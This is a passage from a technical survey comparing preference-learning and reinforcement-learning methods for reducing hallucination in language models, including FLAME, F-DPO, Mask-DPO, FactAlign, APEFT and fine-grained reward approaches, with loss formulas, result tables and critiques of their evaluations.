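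These were narrow tasks in which factual accuracy was almost the only goal. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to general instructions in *FLAME*. Their pilot study first found that training on correctly ordered pairs can still make a model less factual. Llama-2 7B wrote more factual biographies when it could consult retrieved documents, with 55% of claims supported instead of 39%. But when they used these biographies as the preferred responses and the model's unaided ones as the rejected responses, DPO lowered factual precision from 35.7% to 23.5%. DPO on the model's own unaided samples, ranked by precision, raised factual precision from 37.9% to 41.6%. They attribute the drop in the first case to the retrieved facts being new to the model, so that training encouraged it to make statements it had no knowledge to support.

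The main experiments used Llama-2 70B. In the baseline, the model scored its own responses for how well they followed instructions and was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. This made answers more helpful and longer, but on biographies, errors per response rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct facts rose only from 21.1 to 24.6.

FLAME adds a factuality reward, the share of a response's claims that retrieved evidence supports. For each instruction that calls for facts, it pairs the sampled response that has the highest factuality reward with the one that has the lowest, and adds this pair to the ordinary preference pairs. It discards the pair if the two responses' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without this filter, the more factual response might barely answer the question, and DPO would reinforce evasion as well as accuracy.

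Adding these factuality pairs to the baseline's training data raised precision on biographies from 42.3% to 44.9%, and the resulting model won 51.7% of comparisons with the baseline on general instructions. Training on the factuality pairs alone raised precision further, to 47.1%, but lowered the win rate to 40.8%. The full method also changes the earlier fine-tuning stage and reaches 47.9% precision. Most of that gain comes from the change to the earlier stage, which gives 46.3% precision with the ordinary pairs alone.

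Two variations made little difference. Combining the two rewards into one score gave a precision of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, so including factuality seems to matter more than keeping its reward separate. Using all pairs whose factuality rewards differed by at least 0.2, instead of only the best and worst responses, gave a precision of 45.0%. This experiment therefore shows no advantage for widely separated pairs, although in theory they should produce fewer updates in the wrong direction.

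### Flipping and the margin in F-DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, repairs existing preference data. They started from Skywork, which has about 80,000 pairs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini give each response a binary label $h$, with 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. Under their labelling prompt, a response gets a 1 for a single error, an unverifiable statement or even vagueness. To create more hallucinated responses, they also had a language model insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers.

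For a preferred response with label $h_w$ and a rejected one with label $h_l$, the method computes the factuality difference $\Delta h=h_l-h_w$. If $\Delta h$ is negative, the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is not, so the method swaps them. The final training set has 45,000 pairs.

| Original pair (preferred, rejected) | $\Delta h$ | Treatment | Pairs after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
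| Factual, hallucinated | 1 | Keep order, add margin | 20,000, including swapped pairs |
| Hallucinated, factual | −1 | Swap, then add margin | Counted in the row above |
| Both factual | 0 | Ordinary DPO | 15,000 |
| Both hallucinated | 0 | Ordinary DPO | 10,000 |

Let $m$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, preferred minus rejected. F-DPO replaces $m$ with $m-\lambda\Delta h$:

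$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\right]$$

With $\Delta h=0$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\Delta h=1$, the model must favour the factual response by an extra $\lambda$ to reach the same loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) had proposed an offset that grows with the difference in quality between the responses. F-DPO's offset is constant, so it is the same for a response with one wrong date as for a wholly invented one. The closer precedent for F-DPO is SafeDPO, a method for reducing harmful output that also combines label flipping with a fixed margin. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic addition that does not follow from its training objective.

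### What a large offset does to the gradient

The gradient of the F-DPO loss has the same form as that of DPO, and only the weight shared by all tokens in the pair changes:

$$c=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\lambda\,\Delta h-m)\big)$$

Chaduvula and colleagues use $\lambda=100$ for their main results. The weights below are for a pair with $\Delta h=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a common setting chosen here for illustration.

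| Margin already reached, $m$ | $\lambda=0$ (DPO) | $\lambda=20$ | $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and the offset can at most double a pair's weight. This is enough to give pairs with a factuality difference about 62% of the total weight, though they are 44% of the dataset. The offset has a larger effect later in training, because in ordinary DPO the weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. With an offset of 100, the weight stays close to 1 until $m$ approaches 100, so training keeps pushing $m$ higher on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

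Once the weight is close to 1, increasing $\lambda$ further barely changes the gradient. This would explain why Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results for values between 50 and 100. It also means that the loss does little to keep the model close to the reference model, so a low learning rate and a short run (three passes through the data in their case) have to limit the drift.

The offset strengthens every push in a pair equally, including those that raise the probability of errors the judge missed and those that lower the probability of true sentences in the hallucinated response.

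### Results on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven open models on held-out prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate was the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
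| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, and F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven. However, Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than it had before this training, and Gemma-2-9B hallucinated only slightly less than it had before.

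The size of the damage from ordinary DPO may partly reflect how they built the dataset. They balanced the combinations of labels before flipping, so the original share of misordered pairs may differ from that in ordinary preference data.

For five of the models they also separated the effect of flipping from that of the margin. The figures are again hallucination rates.

| Model | Neither (DPO) | Flipping only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
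|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Flipping alone helped every model, but by very different amounts. It more than halved the rate on Qwen2.5-14B and barely changed it on Qwen3-8B. The margin alone helped more than flipping alone on four of the five models. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where flipping alone gave the best result. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three measures that Chaduvula and colleagues report, which may be a copying error.

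They take the success of the margin without flipping as a sign that the margin is robust to noisy labels, but the formula suggests a more specific reason. An unflipped misordered pair has $\Delta h=-1$, so its weight is $\sigma(-\beta(\lambda+m))$, about 0.00005 at the start of training with $\lambda=100$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the margin-only runs used the formula unchanged, those runs effectively discarded the misordered pairs. The last two columns would then compare discarding those pairs with reversing them, and reversing gave lower rates on all five models.

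Evidence from mathematics suggests that the order of a pair does not always matter so much. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with DPO on pairs of worked solutions. The model scored 57.3% when the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one wrong, and 56.6% when the order was reversed. Other differences between the solutions apparently mattered more than whether the final answer was right, and the same could be true of some factual pairs.

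### One judge for the labels and the results

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the trained models, so F-DPO may have taught the models to produce answers that it scores highly as well as to be accurate. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared biases. They found a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, which supports the scores in general but does not rule out a bias that training could exploit.

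Examples in the F-DPO paper show that the judge's factuality scores reflect more than factual accuracy. In one, the prompt is a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The judge gave the DPO model's compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality and the F-DPO model's refusal 9, citing illegality and ethics. Some of the measured reduction in hallucination could therefore be a change in how the models respond to harmful requests.

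TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, does not depend on the judge. On its multiple-choice version with one correct answer, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is good evidence of a real gain, but only for one model. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the differences in the same judge's ratings were much smaller. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, which had the largest gain on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO.

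### Pairs in which both responses are partly false

A binary label cannot rank two responses that both contain errors. Under the strict labelling prompt, a long answer with one wrong date and an answer that is entirely wrong both receive a 1. F-DPO then keeps the original preference, even if that preference favours the worse answer. FactTune and FLAME would usually rank such a pair correctly, because they compare the share of true claims in each response.

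Chaduvula and colleagues removed the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were hallucinated. They conclude that keeping these pairs gives better results, citing Qwen2.5-14B, whose hallucination rate was 0.8% with them and 2.4% without. But the pairs do not seem to help consistently. Without them, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B had lower hallucination rates, and four of the five models tested, including Qwen2.5-14B, had higher average factuality scores.

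Graded labels would recover some of the lost information. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a judge model gives the rejected response a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it agrees with the preferred response on the facts. A second version checks the rejected response against a source document, which also catches errors in details that the preferred response leaves out.

Even a perfect ranking achieves little when the two responses are about equally accurate, because training still shifts the probability of nearly half the sentences in the wrong direction. To reduce that share, training has to treat sentences within the same response differently from one another.

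## Preference learning on sentences and single facts

Mask-DPO, by Gu and colleagues, ranks and pairs whole responses, as FactTune does, but leaves some sentences out of the DPO loss. It excludes false sentences in the preferred response, which the loss would make more likely, and true sentences in the rejected response, which the loss would make less likely.

### Sampling, annotation and the masked loss

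The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes 32 answers to each question. ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinated sentences, then labels every sentence "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" or "unverifiable". Sentences with the last two labels count as hallucinated, and the rest count as correct.

An answer's score is its share of correct sentences. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected response. Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the two answers are identical, if the preferred one has no correct sentence, or if the rejected one has no hallucinated sentence. In the last two cases, the mask would leave one of the responses with nothing to train on.

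Let $a_i$ be 1 if the annotator finds a hallucination in sentence $u_i$ of the preferred response and 0 otherwise, and let $b_j$ be the same for sentence $v_j$ of the rejected response. The masked log-ratios are

$$M_w=\sum_{i:\,a_i=0}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u_i\mid x,u_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u_i\mid x,u_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j:\,b_j=1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v_j\mid x,v_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v_j\mid x,v_{<j})}$$

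and they replace the full log-ratios in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta M_w-\beta M_l\right)\right]$$

The table applies this to two invented four-sentence biographies of Yo-Yo Ma. The preferred biography has three true sentences and the rejected one has two.

| Response | Sentence | True? | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Ma was born in Paris. | Yes | Up | Up |
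| Preferred | He was born in 1951. | No | Up, wrong direction | Ignored |
| Preferred | He plays the cello. | Yes | Up | Up |
| Preferred | He has performed at the Sydney Opera House. | Yes | Up | Up |
| Rejected | Ma was born in Paris. | Yes | Down, wrong direction | Ignored |
| Rejected | He plays the flute. | No | Down | Down |
| Rejected | He has made albums with the violinist Lang Lang. | No | Down | Down |
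| Rejected | He has performed at the Sydney Opera House. | Yes | Down, wrong direction | Ignored |

DPO pushes the probability of three of the eight sentences in the wrong direction. Mask-DPO pushes on only five sentences, all in the right direction if the annotator's verdicts are correct. The sentence about Paris opens both biographies, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on it cancel exactly, while Mask-DPO keeps only the upward push.

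The mask excludes the false birth year from the loss but doesn't correct it. Training on the pair doesn't directly make "1951" less likely or teach the model that the year was 1955. If the model already tends to write 1951, this pair changes that tendency only through side effects of its other updates to shared parameters.

The false sentence also stays in the context for later sentences. Training makes "He plays the cello" more likely after a text that contains the wrong year, so the model is trained to continue correctly after an error but not to go back and fix it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on image descriptions, criticises Mask-DPO for not fully considering how the masked parts affect learning. In its own method, the loss also skips the text before the trained sentence, and the choice of that text had a large effect on the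 results.

The mask removes more wrong pushes when the paired answers are closer in accuracy. The untrained model's answers had about five sentences, of which 49% were correct. If each sentence's correctness were independent of the others, the best of 32 such answers would be about 92% correct and the worst about 7%, and plain DPO would push only about 7% of sentences the wrong way. But some questions are harder than others, so answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together. The actual pairs are therefore probably closer in accuracy than this, which leaves more wrong pushes for the mask to remove.

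### How much of the gain comes from the mask

Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics that did not appear in training. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2, which measures the share of correct sentences, and FActScore, which measures the share of supported claims.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| FactTune (pairs ranked by FActScore) | 56.83% | 22.67% |
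| DPO without a mask (pairs ranked by ANAH-v2) | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Plain DPO with the same annotator accounts for 19.3 of the 28.3 points gained on the ANAH-v2 score, and the mask accounts for 9.1. On FActScore, the mask accounts for 2.1 of the 6.1 points gained. The two judges' accuracy scores for the answers differ greatly, but the mask accounts for about a third of the improvement on both.

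The annotator that ranks the pairs may matter as much as the mask. FactTune also uses DPO without a mask, and Gu and colleagues describe the choice of annotator as the main difference between it and their own unmasked run. Replacing FActScore with ANAH-v2 for the ranking added 11.6 points to the ANAH-v2 score, more than the mask did, but only 0.8 points to FActScore. Some of the 11.6 points may reflect answers that suit ANAH-v2, since it both ranked the training pairs and judged the results. On FActScore, which gives the more independent comparison, the mask added more than the change of annotator did.

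The sentence counts are consistent with the idea that plain DPO suppresses true statements. Across all test questions, the untrained model wrote 461 correct and 476 hallucinated sentences. Plain DPO cut hallucinated sentences to 206, but correct ones also fell slightly, to 447. With the mask, the model wrote 548 correct and 161 hallucinated sentences. The difference is much smaller on FActScore, which counted 5.9 supported claims per answer with the mask, 5.7 without it and 6.0 before training.

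The disagreement may be partly because ANAH-v2 scores a sentence with no facts as correct. If the preferred response contains such a sentence, the mask keeps it and training makes it more likely, so a model can raise its score with introductions and general remarks. In the paper's example of a question about what a hei-tiki is, the reference document describes a Māori pendant that serves as a fertility symbol. The trained model's answer includes a line announcing some key facts and a statement that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented.

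Other choices affected scores as much as the mask did. When Gu and colleagues sampled the 32 answers at a temperature of 0.25, which makes them more alike, Mask-DPO scored 65.3%, less than plain DPO at the default temperature of 0.8. The mask also did not prevent the problem that Lin and colleagues found in *FLAME*. When the model was given a reference document when writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, masked training lowered its score by about ten points, to 39.4%.

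Finer credit assignment doesn't help if the labels are poor. Gu and colleagues also tried SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate a reward for each token. It scored 58.5%, ten points below plain DPO. They suggest that the separate model could not judge the tokens well because its training had not covered this kind of question.

Chaduvula and colleagues object that Mask-DPO needs fine-grained annotations and makes training more expensive. The annotation is large, covering about 257,000 answers (32 for each of 8,046 questions). However, any method that ranks answers by their share of correct sentences needs the same sentence labels, and the mask only reuses them. The objection is therefore stronger when Mask-DPO is compared with F-DPO, which uses a single yes-or-no label per response, than when it is compared with FactTune or FLAME.

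### New topics and the claim about knowledge

Mask-DPO raised precision on biographies even though its training data contained none. However, its answers contained fewer correct facts than before training. FactTune had nearly the same precision on biographies (38.0% against Mask-DPO's 39.4%) and more correct facts per answer (15.9 against 12.2). Gu and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training only on the ANAH questions, so the biography results do not show whether the mask itself helps outside the training domain.

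Adding questions on new topics helped more than adding questions on topics already covered. With 2,682 questions, the model scored 69.0% when each question was on a different topic and 65.0% when the questions covered only 894 topics. With twice as many questions, the difference was smaller, at 73.0% against 71.6%. The score was still rising when all the data had been used.

To explain why training on some topics improves answers on others, they propose that a model stores topics in a kind of network and hallucinates when it confuses neighbouring ones. Training on one topic would then also make its neighbours easier to tell apart. They split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them, measuring distance with the model's internal representations. Training on the near half gave 73.4% and on the far half 68.9%, whereas two random halves differed by 0.6 points.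 This is reasonable evidence that the benefit spreads mainly to related topics.

Gu and colleagues also claim that training changed the model's internal knowledge, not just how often it produces certain answers. Their evidence comes from sampling many answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest ANAH-v2 score. They argue that if training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of samples grows, which is what an earlier study of mathematical reasoning found.

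| Answers sampled per question | Before training | After Mask-DPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

The gap shrank by more than 40%, although they state that it does not gradually close. Part of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, since no score can exceed 100%, and the trained model's share of hallucinated sentences is less than a third of the untrained model's.

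Even a gap at 256 samples would not prove the claim. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of finding a correct answer among 256 samples is about 23%. If training raises the frequency to one in 50, the chance becomes 99%. This gap is very wide, but training only made the correct answer more frequent, and the model could already produce it.

Selecting answers by their share of correct sentences also favours short and vague ones, and the trained model's answers were shorter, at about four sentences instead of five. The number of correct facts per answer, measured by FActScore, stayed the same on the ANAH questions and fell on the biographies, whereas better access to facts would be expected to raise it. These results fit the explanation that the model learned to leave out doubtful statements at least as well as the explanation that its knowledge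 improved.

### A separate loss for each sentence

Mask-DPO can only ignore a false sentence in the preferred response, because DPO gives a direction to a whole response. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, avoid this by building on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs no pairs. KTO labels each response "chosen" or "rejected" on its own. If $r$ is the log-ratio of a response between the current model and the reference model, and $z_0$ is the model's average drift from the reference, the value of a response is

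$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if chosen}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}$$

and training increases this value. Because no pairing is necessary, Huang and Chen can apply the same formula to single sentences, treating each as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it. They call this sentence-level version fKTO and add it to the response-level loss:

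$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}$$

A sentence counts as chosen only if all its claims are supported. If one of four claims is false, training lowers the probability of the other three as well, so the problem of mixed labels remains on a smaller scale.

At the response level, an answer counts as chosen if its $F_1@100$, which combines precision and recall with $K=100$, is above 0.75. An answer with 50 claims, all supported, scores only 0.67 and counts as rejected. The response-level loss then makes its true sentences less likely, while the sentence-level loss makes them more likely.

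We can estimate which loss is stronger from the published settings ($\beta=0.1$ for responses, $\beta_f=0.5$ for sentences and $\lambda=2$) if we assume that chosen and rejected items have equal weight. At the start of training, the response-level loss pushes each token with a strength of $\beta/4=0.025$. The sentence-level loss averages over the response's $n$ sentences, so it pushes each token with a strength of $\lambda\beta_f/(4n)=0.25/n$. The two are equal for a response of ten sentences. In a longer rejected response, the response-level loss is stronger, so the net push on a true sentence is still downward, though weaker than without the sentence-level loss.

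Huang and Chen trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on general preference data and on questions about 38 topics. They used GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia to check the claims. The table gives results after one round of training.

| Training of Gemma 2B | $F_1@100$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.7% | 77.4% |
| General preference data only | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| With factuality data, response-level loss only | 73.1% | 73.3% |
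| With factuality data, both losses | 77.1% | 78.4% |

Without the sentence-level loss, the model's $F_1$ rose but its precision fell below the starting point, which means it made more claims and a smaller share of them were supported. With it, precision ended slightly above the starting point. This difference in precision shows the benefit more clearly than the four-point difference in $F_1$. However, the added loss also gives the factuality data more weight in training, and Huang and Chen did not test whether a heavier response-level loss would have had some of the same effect. They also report that fKTO occasionally made training unstable.

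Two more rounds, each using new samples from the updated model, raised $F_1$ to 86.5%. Precision rose only about two points over the course of preference training, to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. Huang and Chen's model therefore improved mainly by producing more claims per answer, unlike Gu and colleagues' model, which improved by producing fewer false statements.

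In a separate run, Huang and Chen trained on only 19 of the topics. $F_1$ reached 76.5% on those topics and 72.2% on the other 19, compared with 69.5% and 68.2% for general preference data alone. Some of the benefit carried over to new topics, where the gain was four points instead of seven. On biographies, the full three-round training raised FActScore from 57.0% to 59.8%.

### True-or-false pairs about single facts

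In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose APEFT, which leaves the pairs of long responses unchanged and adds pairs about single facts. They first made about 2,700 pairs of biographies for each of two Llama models and ranked the two biographies in each pair by FActScore. ChatGPT then split the biographies into single facts, and the model under training classified each fact as true or false several times. They kept only the facts on which its answers varied, since the model has partly learned these. The prompt of each new pair asks whether the fact is true, with the correct answer as the preferred response and the incorrect one as the rejected response.

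For a false claim such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute", training would therefore favour the answer "false" over "true". It would not directly lower the probability that the model writes "flutist" in a biography, so the method depends on better judgement of claims carrying over into writing.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 44 biographies and on three sets outside the training domain: 100 open-ended requests, 986 questions with a false premise, and 946 short factual questions. The table below shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, with FActScore in the first two columns and accuracy in the next two.

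| Training data | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Biography pairs | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Biography pairs and single facts | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Biography pairs and random questions | 91.8% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 77.9% | 72.9% |

Training on biographies alone improved biographies but made the model much more likely to accept a false premise. The single-fact pairs partly reversed this effect, although the average remained below that of the untrained model. With three of the four other preference algorithms tested, the single-fact pairs raised the average above the untrained level, mostly through large gains on false premises. Practice in calling statements false may simply have prepared the model for such questions.

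The effect on long answers varied by model. On the open-ended requests, adding single-fact pairs raised the scores of the older Llama 2 7B with all five algorithms and lowered those of Llama 3 with all five. Control pairs made from random trivia questions about the same people gave a lower average than the single-fact pairs in nine of ten comparisons, but did about as well or better on short questions. The results support using pairs drawn from the model's own doubtful claims to prevent biography training from damaging other skills, but not as a reliable way to make long answers more accurate.

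Yuan, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results outside the training domain to "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed the model's behaviour there. They found that DPO changed about a third as many of Llama 2's word choices on open-ended requests as on biographies. That may explain the small gains on open-ended requests, but not Llama 3's 27-point fall on false premises, which is a large change in behaviour.

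They also found that adding more biography pairs soon stopped helping and that accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. Gu and colleagues' scores kept rising with more data, perhaps because their questions covered thousands of topics instead of a single type of request.

### Corrected segments in image descriptions

Researchers working on models that describe images met the problem of mixed responses early. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted that annotators often cannot agree which of two long descriptions is better, because each has its own errors. They therefore asked annotators to correct the hallucinated parts of a single description, and used the corrected text as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. They collected 1,400 such pairs, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments per description.

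This removes most of the conflict. A true sentence in the rejected response also appears in the preferred one, so the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. Unlike a mask, the correction also shows the model what it should have written. The cancellation is incomplete for text that follows a correction, as in Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' analysis of pairs that differ in one token.

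To strengthen the signal further, Yu and colleagues multiply the log-probabilities of corrected segments by five, keep unchanged text at a weight of one, and divide by the total weight:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+5\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If each corrected segment had three words, corrections would make up about 12% of an average description but 41% of the weight.

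The weighting had only a small effect. Human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of the responses of the original model, Muffin. After fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images, the rate was 65.1%. Plain DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5%, and adding the weighting lowered it to 55.5%, a difference of three responses out of the 146 tested. The corrected pairs seem to have helped more. Training on 200 of them worked about as well as training on ten times as many conventional rankings from another project, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

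*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) used an extended version of the same dataset, with 5,000 pairs. It combined four losses: ordinary DPO, a segment-level loss with Yu and colleagues' weighting, a token-level term, and a loss that teaches the model to prefer the correct image over a noisy copy for a given description. The token-level term compares the probability distributions of the current and reference models at every position. It doesn't use labels for whether each token is true, so it is fine-grained only in how it is calculated.

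After plain DPO, LLaVA-1.6, an open image-and-text model, mentioned objects that were not in the picture in 11.0% of its responses on one benchmark. The full method reduced this to 4.9%. The rate was 8.6% without the segment-level loss, 6.1% without the token-level term, and 9.2% without the image loss. The segment-level loss therefore mattered more here than the weighting did in the earlier work, but slightly less than the image loss, which does not depend on how finely the text is labelled. On another benchmark, the full method lowered the share of relevant objects that the descriptions covered from 61.0% to 57.8%, while plain DPO left it unchanged.

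The methods differ most clearly in what they do with true sentences in a rejected response and false ones in a preferred response.

| Method | True sentence in a rejected response | False sentence in a preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Less likely | More likely |
| Mask-DPO | Ignored | Ignored |
| FactAlign | Response-level loss pushes down, sentence-level loss pushes up | Response-level loss pushes up, sentence-level loss pushes down |
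| APEFT | Less likely, but a separate pair may teach that it is true | More likely, but a separate pair may teach that it is false |
| RLHF-V and CHiP | Also in the preferred response, so the pushes largely cancel | Rare, because annotators have corrected it |

The method in the last row requires corrected pairs. Fu and colleagues find hallucinated segments by comparing the two texts and marking every segment of more than two tokens that appears only in the rejected one. If the two texts were independently sampled answers, the comparison would also mark true sentences that the preferred answer lacked, and the extra weight would make them even less likely than plain DPO does.

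## Rewards for claims and tokens in reinforcement learning

Mask-DPO and similar methods mostly train on fixed pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses during training, and a verifier's judgment of one part of a response can set both the direction and the strength of the update for that part. Researchers must still decide where in the text to place each reward and how large the reward for a true statement should be relative to the penalty for a false one.

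### Rewards at the end of each segment

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced the framework that later methods build on. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. One judges whether each part of a sentence is relevant, another whether each sentence is factually correct, and a third whether the whole answer is complete. Each pays its reward at the last token of the segment it has judged, so the reward at token $t$ is

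$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j\mathbf{1}[t=T_j^k]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $w_k$ is a weight. The final term penalises drift from the starting model.

They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm whose second network estimates the reward still to come. Without discounting, the advantage of a token is the sum of all rewards from that point on, minus the estimate $V(s_t)$:

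$$A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}-V(s_t)$$

In an example from the paper, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence says falsely that it takes longer, and the second says correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there. The false sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for falsehood, a total of −0.2. The true sentence gets 0.8, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the second network predicts a remaining reward of 1.5 at the start and 0.9 after the first sentence. The actual reward from the start is −0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the first word of the false sentence has an advantage of 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. The actual reward after the first sentence is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the first word of the true sentence has an advantage of 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2.

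A reward at the end of a sentence therefore also affects everything before it, with the same benefit and added noise as in the step-level variant of GRPO. How well the advantages separate true from false sentences depends on how accurate the second network's estimates are.

The cleanest comparison in the paper is about toxicity, not truth. In one run, GPT-2 large received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of its text. In another, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity it caused. The drops sum to the initial toxicity minus the final toxicity, so the two runs had the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differed only in its timing. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

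Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, an older Google model, to answer questions accurately from supplied passages. As measured by their factuality reward model, 74.9% of sentences were free of errors before this training, 78.1% after training on ordinary human preferences, and 81.6% after training with the fine-grained rewards. Human annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answers to the preference-trained model's in 30.5% of cases and judged them worse in 24.5%.

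This second comparison changes the quality of the judgements as well as their placement. The preference reward model agreed with human choices on 57.2% of pairs, while the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Annotators needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback, so asking them to mark specific errors gave more usable labels in the same time. Some of the gain probably came from those labels rather than from finer credit assignment.

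The rewards also competed. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three-quarters longer, as the model copied from the passages. Removing the factuality reward made them shorter and more direct, and reduced the share of error-free sentences on the development set from 82.5% to 64.0%. Longer answers were more accurate here because the extra text came from the passages, which a model writing from memory would not have.

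### Statement verdicts as token rewards

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) labels single statements instead of sentences and uses a language model instead of human annotators. In its method, RLFH, the model under training splits its own response into sentences and then into statements. It compares each statement with retrieved documents and gives it one of five labels: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.

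A statement's truthfulness reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{truth}}=\alpha\,f(k_{\mathrm{truth}})\,\lvert g(k_{\mathrm{info}})\rvert$$

where $f$ turns the verdict into a positive or negative number, $g$ turns the informativeness rating into a weight, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. An error about something important therefore costs more than an error about a detail. A text-matching algorithm finds the statement in the response, and the reward goes to its last token. Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward that grows with the logarithm of its summed ratings, so extra statements add less and less. PPO then spreads these rewards over the earlier tokens.

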